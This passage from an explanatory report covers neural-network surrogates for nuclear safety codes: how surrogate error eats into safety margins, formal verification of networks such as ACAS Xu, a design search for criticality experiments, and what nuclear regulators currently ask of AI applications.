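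Westinghouse's first realistic method for analyzing large pipe breaks, which the NRC approved in 1996, fitted simple formulas called response surfaces to code results and then sampled these non-neural surrogates. Its successor, which the NRC approved in 2004, dropped the surrogates and ran the code 124 times.

A dynamic risk study that applied the 59-run rule separately to each of 30,000 accident sequences would need 1.77 million runs. If each run took a day on one processor, 100 processors would need about 48 years to finish them. The analyst could instead sample sequences and uncertain inputs together, but 59 such runs would have only about a 0.6% chance of including a sequence that makes up one in 10,000 of the total. Risk analysts care about such rare sequences, so a fast surrogate is useful here.

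### Subtracting the surrogate's error from the margin

Wu lists five sources of uncertainty in a simulated result: the inputs, the numerical method, missing or wrong physics, the measurements, and the error of any surrogate used in place of the code. The surrogate's error takes up part of the margin to the safety limit.

Suppose an analyst runs a surrogate on 146 random cases of a pipe break, and the highest cladding temperature is 1,090 °C. The analyst also runs the code on 146 further random cases, and the surrogate's worst underprediction there is 70 degrees. Finally, experiments suggest an allowance of 30 degrees for errors in the code that the random inputs do not cover. (All the temperatures are invented.)

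| Step | Temperature | Margin to 1,204 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Highest surrogate result | 1,090 °C | 114 degrees |
| Add the surrogate's worst underprediction | 1,160 °C | 44 degrees |
| Add the allowance for the code | 1,190 °C | 14 degrees |

The accident still passes, but the surrogate alone has used up more than half of the original margin.

The sample size is 146 rather than 59 because the calculation now combines two statistical bounds, and either can fail. Let $s$ be the surrogate's result, $m$ the code's, and $s^*$ and $e^*$ the bounds of 1,090 °C and 70 degrees. The code's result can exceed $s^*+e^*$ only if $s$ exceeds $s^*$ or the underprediction exceeds $e^*$, so

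$$P(m > s^*+e^*) \le P(s > s^*) + P(m-s > e^*)$$

To keep the total at 5%, the analyst can allow 2.5% for each term and require 97.5% confidence in each bound. Each bound then needs 146 cases, since $1-0.975^{146}$ is just above 0.975.

The surrogate runs take almost no time, but the 146 code runs are more than twice the 59 that would have settled the question without a surrogate. Training it requires further code runs, so the surrogate saves computing time only if one set of test runs can support many studies that draw their cases from the same mix.

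An average error cannot replace the worst-case allowance. About 11% of the rollouts that passed Jeong and colleagues' screen missed the peak core-exit temperature by more than 100 K. If at least half of those predictions were too low, an allowance of 100 K, which is nearly the whole margin in the example, would cover less than 95% of cases.

### Proving bounds on a network

Formal verification can prove a statement about every input in a region, whereas held-back runs test a network only at particular points. For example, a proof could show that the predicted critical heat flux stays below some value for all pressures between 7 and 16 megapascals. The program, called a verifier, either finds a proof, finds a counterexample (an input that breaks the statement), or runs out of time without an answer.

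Verification works best on networks whose units replace negative numbers with zero. Each unit is then either on, passing its input through, or off. Once the on/off pattern is fixed, the whole network is a linear formula, and finding its largest value over a box of inputs is easy. But 300 units have $2^{300}$ patterns, about $10^{90}$, so the verifier has to avoid checking them one by one. It does this with bounds. Take the tiny network

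$$f(x) = \max(0,x) + \max(0,-x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

and suppose an engineer needs a proof that $f$ never exceeds 1.5. Each term is at most 1, so a quick bound on the sum is 2, which is too loose. The verifier then splits the region at zero. On the left the first term is 0 and $f$ is at most 1, and on the right the second term is 0 and $f$ is again at most 1. Two short calculations have covered infinitely many inputs.

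The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. An early prototype stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Researchers compressed the table into 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and both aircraft's speeds, and 300 hidden units in six layers. It returns a score for each of five pieces of advice (no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

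In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of these networks. One is that the advice is never "no turn needed" when another aircraft is approaching from straight ahead within a certain range of distances, and they proved it for all 42 networks on which they tested it. Another requires a low score for "no turn needed" when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. They proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on four. They also found that, in the same harmless situation, 35 of 36 networks could give "no turn needed" the worst score of the five possible pieces of advice, so the system would order an unnecessary turn. In another test, the verifier took about 11 hours to find a case that ordinary testing could easily have missed, in which a network abandoned a weak left turn for advice that the property did not allow.

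Verifiers have become much faster since. In *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, Bak, Liu and Johnson describe a 2021 contest that included 186 checks on the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of about two minutes each. The leading programs solved nearly all of them. The following year's contest included an image classifier with 138 million weights, but the checks on it covered only tiny changes to individual images. The difficulty depends on the size of the input region as well as the size of the network.

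A proof covers only the stated property. The ten ACAS Xu properties concern single pieces of advice, but the system is meant to prevent collisions over a whole encounter. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), Bak and Tran analysed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft. They found encounters that ended in a collision, even assuming perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the advice and an intruder flying in a straight line. Proofs also usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard used rounding alone to make verified networks violate their proven properties.

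Power-grid researchers have verified networks that imitate an optimiser, which finds the cheapest way for power stations to meet demand without overloading any line. The networks return nearly the same plan much faster. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, calculated the worst overload such a network could cause for any demand in a given range. They tested networks with three hidden layers of 50 units on grids with up to 300 connection points, and the proven worst case was up to ten times the worst they found by sampling. The proven worst case lay at the edge of the demand range, and training on a wider range than the network would face in use reduced it.

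That team could also bound how far the network's plan could be from the best plan, because simple equations and inequalities define the best plan in their simplified grid model. A system code has no such description, because it reaches its answer through millions of repeated corrections. A verifier therefore cannot prove that a surrogate stays within 50 degrees of MAAP, except where an engineer has already run MAAP. The verifier can prove simpler statements, for example that a predicted water level never falls below zero or that more injected water never lowers the next predicted level.

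Critical heat flux networks look like good candidates for formal verification, since they have only four or five inputs. A check on the largest possible output would have caught the corrected Biasi formula that predicted 45 times the measured limit in one tube. A 72-hour rollout is far harder to verify. Each prediction by Jeong and colleagues' network depends on 200 inputs, and the verifier would have to carry its bounds through 279 steps. Bounds usually widen at every step, so they would probably be too wide to be useful long before the third day.

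### Uses in order of consequence

How much of this evidence a surrogate needs depends on what happens when it is wrong and whether anything else catches the error. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), sorts uses by how serious a failure would be and how far the system acts without people. Where failure would be serious, the main distinction is whether people can check the output before anyone acts on it.

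| Use | Effect of a wrong prediction | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Design search | Wasted effort, or a better design overlooked | A run of the full code on the chosen design |
| Training simulator | Staff learn a wrong response | Instructors, and code runs of the same exercise |
| Operator advice | A wrong action during an accident | Staff and instruments, if there is time |
| Automatic protection | Equipment acts wrongly or fails to act | An independent protection system |

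A design search can tolerate large surrogate errors. Savage, Burnett and Price (*Gradient-based optimization of nuclear criticality experiments using neural surrogate eigenvalue sensitivities*, 2026) looked for laboratory experiments that would resemble a transport cask for uranium enriched to 20%. Such an experiment is useful if errors in the nuclear data would affect it and the cask in the same way, which is measured by a similarity score. A score of 0.9 counts as similar, and below 0.8 the cask's designers have to accept a penalty on their safety margin. For one flooded condition of the cask, an earlier search had found no existing experiment that scored as high as 0.8.

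Each design was a 64 × 64 grid of four materials, mirrored so that only a quarter of the grid could vary, which still leaves about $10^{616}$ possible designs. The team trained a network on 3,000 random designs calculated with OpenMC, a program that follows individual neutrons. They then started from 500 random grids for each condition of the cask and changed the materials in whichever direction raised the predicted score. They recalculated the highest-scoring designs in OpenMC and kept the best.

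| Condition of the cask | Score predicted by the network | Score from OpenMC | Neutron multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.982 | 0.978 | 0.972 |
| Flooded, little neutron absorber | 0.846 | 0.813 | 1.065 |
| Flooded, more neutron absorber | 0.927 | 0.933 | 1.079 |

All the final scores come from rechecking the designs in OpenMC, so they don't depend on the network's accuracy. In the second row, the network's prediction for its own best design was 0.033 too high, enough to matter near the threshold of 0.8. A search for the highest predictions tends to pick designs whose predictions are too high. The network's error was also 3.5 times as large on regular patterns, such as checkerboards and concentric squares, as on designs like those in its training set.

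The last column shows a fault that no accuracy score for the network would have revealed. An experiment needs a neutron multiplication of at least 1 to sustain a chain reaction, and the dry design is below that. Savage and colleagues left this requirement out of the search, and they name the omission as the method's main shortcoming. Westinghouse presented a similar application, a machine-learning tool for choosing where to place fuel assemblies in a core, at a 2025 symposium listed in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*.

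Training simulators have no such final check in each session, and trainees may not notice a wrong response. The order of events and the direction of changes matter more than exact temperatures. A simulator that taught staff to expect the water level to fall when it would really rise would do harm even if its average error were small. Developers can check a fixed list of exercises against the full code in advance, which is much easier than checking every accident a plant might have.

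Operator advice is harder to justify because staff may have only minutes to check it. Ayodeji and colleagues list a 2020 support tool trained on MELCOR runs. An emergency team with several hours can check such a tool's forecast against a system code, but a forecast that arrives ten minutes before a decision is close to automatic control in practice.

Testing can hardly show that a surrogate is reliable enough for automatic protection. Reactor protection systems commonly have to fail less than about once in 10,000 demands. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, an engineer would need about 30,000 random tests without a failure, because $0.9999^{30{,}000}$ is about 0.05. Each test of a severe-accident surrogate needs a run of the physics code for comparison. The tests would also have to match the accidents the plant will face, and nobody knows what those accidents will be.

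### What regulators ask for

In their joint paper, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC reach a similar view by different reasoning. They write that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance because such systems have too many internal states. They recommend getting the assurance from the surrounding design, where a conventional system can limit the range of an AI's outputs and an independent system can deal with its failures. They also advise using the simplest technology that does the job, which in many plants would be a lookup table or a faster code. They warn that in some applications the consequences of failure may make AI very hard to justify.

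An AI system can create a safety risk indirectly. For example, it might recommend less maintenance on a turbine, which no one would class as safety equipment. If the turbine then trips more often, each trip places a demand on the reactor's protection systems. A surrogate used only to plan power changes could also increase these demands.

International bodies have mostly offered advice on how to deploy AI. The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025) describes adoption as at an early stage, with pilot projects and limited deployment. The IAEA presents its recommendations as expert opinion, not as a consensus of its member states. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) ran an exercise in which regulators, operators and developers worked through a mock safety case for an AI system that detects anomalies in live plant data. According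 to the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, participants found that technical justification was still difficult and that explainability alone was not enough for uses with serious consequences. The NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* recommends several independent layers of protection against the remaining risk.

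The most concrete picture of a review comes from a rehearsal. Vilim, Munson and Dennis (2025), in *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?*, describe how Argonne National Laboratory prepared a mock application and Sandia evaluated it, with the NRC taking part. The application monitored a system that purifies liquid sodium, using a physics-based model and probabilistic reasoning to find faulty parts. It was not a neural surrogate, but most of the reviewers' questions would apply to one:

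- How did the developers divide the data for training, tuning and testing?
- How does accuracy vary with each input?
- How can anyone check that the uncertainty estimates are right?
- What performance must the system reach before deployment?
- How will staff decide that it needs recalibration?

Some of these would be difficult for published surrogates. For example, Jeong and colleagues did some of their tuning on their test scenarios. Vilim and colleagues also note that the most accurate model might not give the safest system, and they leave a method for deriving the required accuracy from its effect on safety to future work. The margin calculation above is a simple version for one temperature, but it becomes much harder when a prediction influences a person's decision. The laboratories expected to publish their report in early 2026, but it was still listed as a draft in the agenda for an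 NRC symposium that March.

In an assessment published in October 2024, the NRC also reviewed more than 500 of its regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the regulations, and found possible gaps in 71. A surrogate for a system code would probably fall under "special computations", one of the eight categories listed by Nuclear Engineering International, which covers calculations in which machine learning could draw on existing databases. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reports that an NRC group then weighed nine ways to respond. The group preferred new guidance, including one general guide on AI, and ranked new rulemaking among the less desirable options. Dennis acknowledges that without guidance both applicants and reviewers find it hard to tell whether an application is complete.

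The NRC's more recent work is on equipment monitoring. *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers* (Iyengar, 2026) describes a way to set the depth of a review from four factors: how much the component matters to plant risk, whether the monitoring describes, diagnoses or predicts, what a failure would lead to, and how proven the method is. A neural surrogate that predicts a severe accident would score badly on the last three. The NRC published a report on this approach in February 2026, and in May it was still developing a way to evaluate machine learning for monitoring passive components.

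### What is binding

None of these papers and presentations is binding. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC say that their joint paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and that acceptance by one of them does not commit the others. Even the NRC's regulatory guides leave an applicant free to propose another method. The binding rules, such as US reactor licensing regulations and the conditions in each plant's licence, apply to a neural network as they do to any other calculation. The US rule on pipe breaks requires comparison with applicable experiments and an account of the uncertainty, whatever kind of model calculates the temperature.

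The NRC said in November 2026 that its existing framework is generally sufficient for AI, though more guidance may help in some areas. (A presidential order of September 2026 made the agency call the technology "super intelligence".) The NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) page lists a steering committee, a workshop and a strategic plan as accomplishments, but no regulatory guide on AI.

None of these documents mentions a licence that relies on a neural surrogate of a system code. Two precedents come close. Westinghouse's 1996 method used response surfaces as surrogates of a code, but these were simple formulas that a reviewer could plot and inspect. Dennis also points to earlier NRC evaluations of machine learning for monitoring plant instruments. In those applications, the network's estimate could be compared with live readings from the same plant, but no such readings exist for a severe-accident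 surrogate.

A neural formula for critical heat flux seems to have a clearer route to approval. The NRC already reviews fitted formulas for this limit against bundle experiments, and its staff have direct experience with the networks because the agency entered one in the benchmark that Le Corre and colleagues organised.
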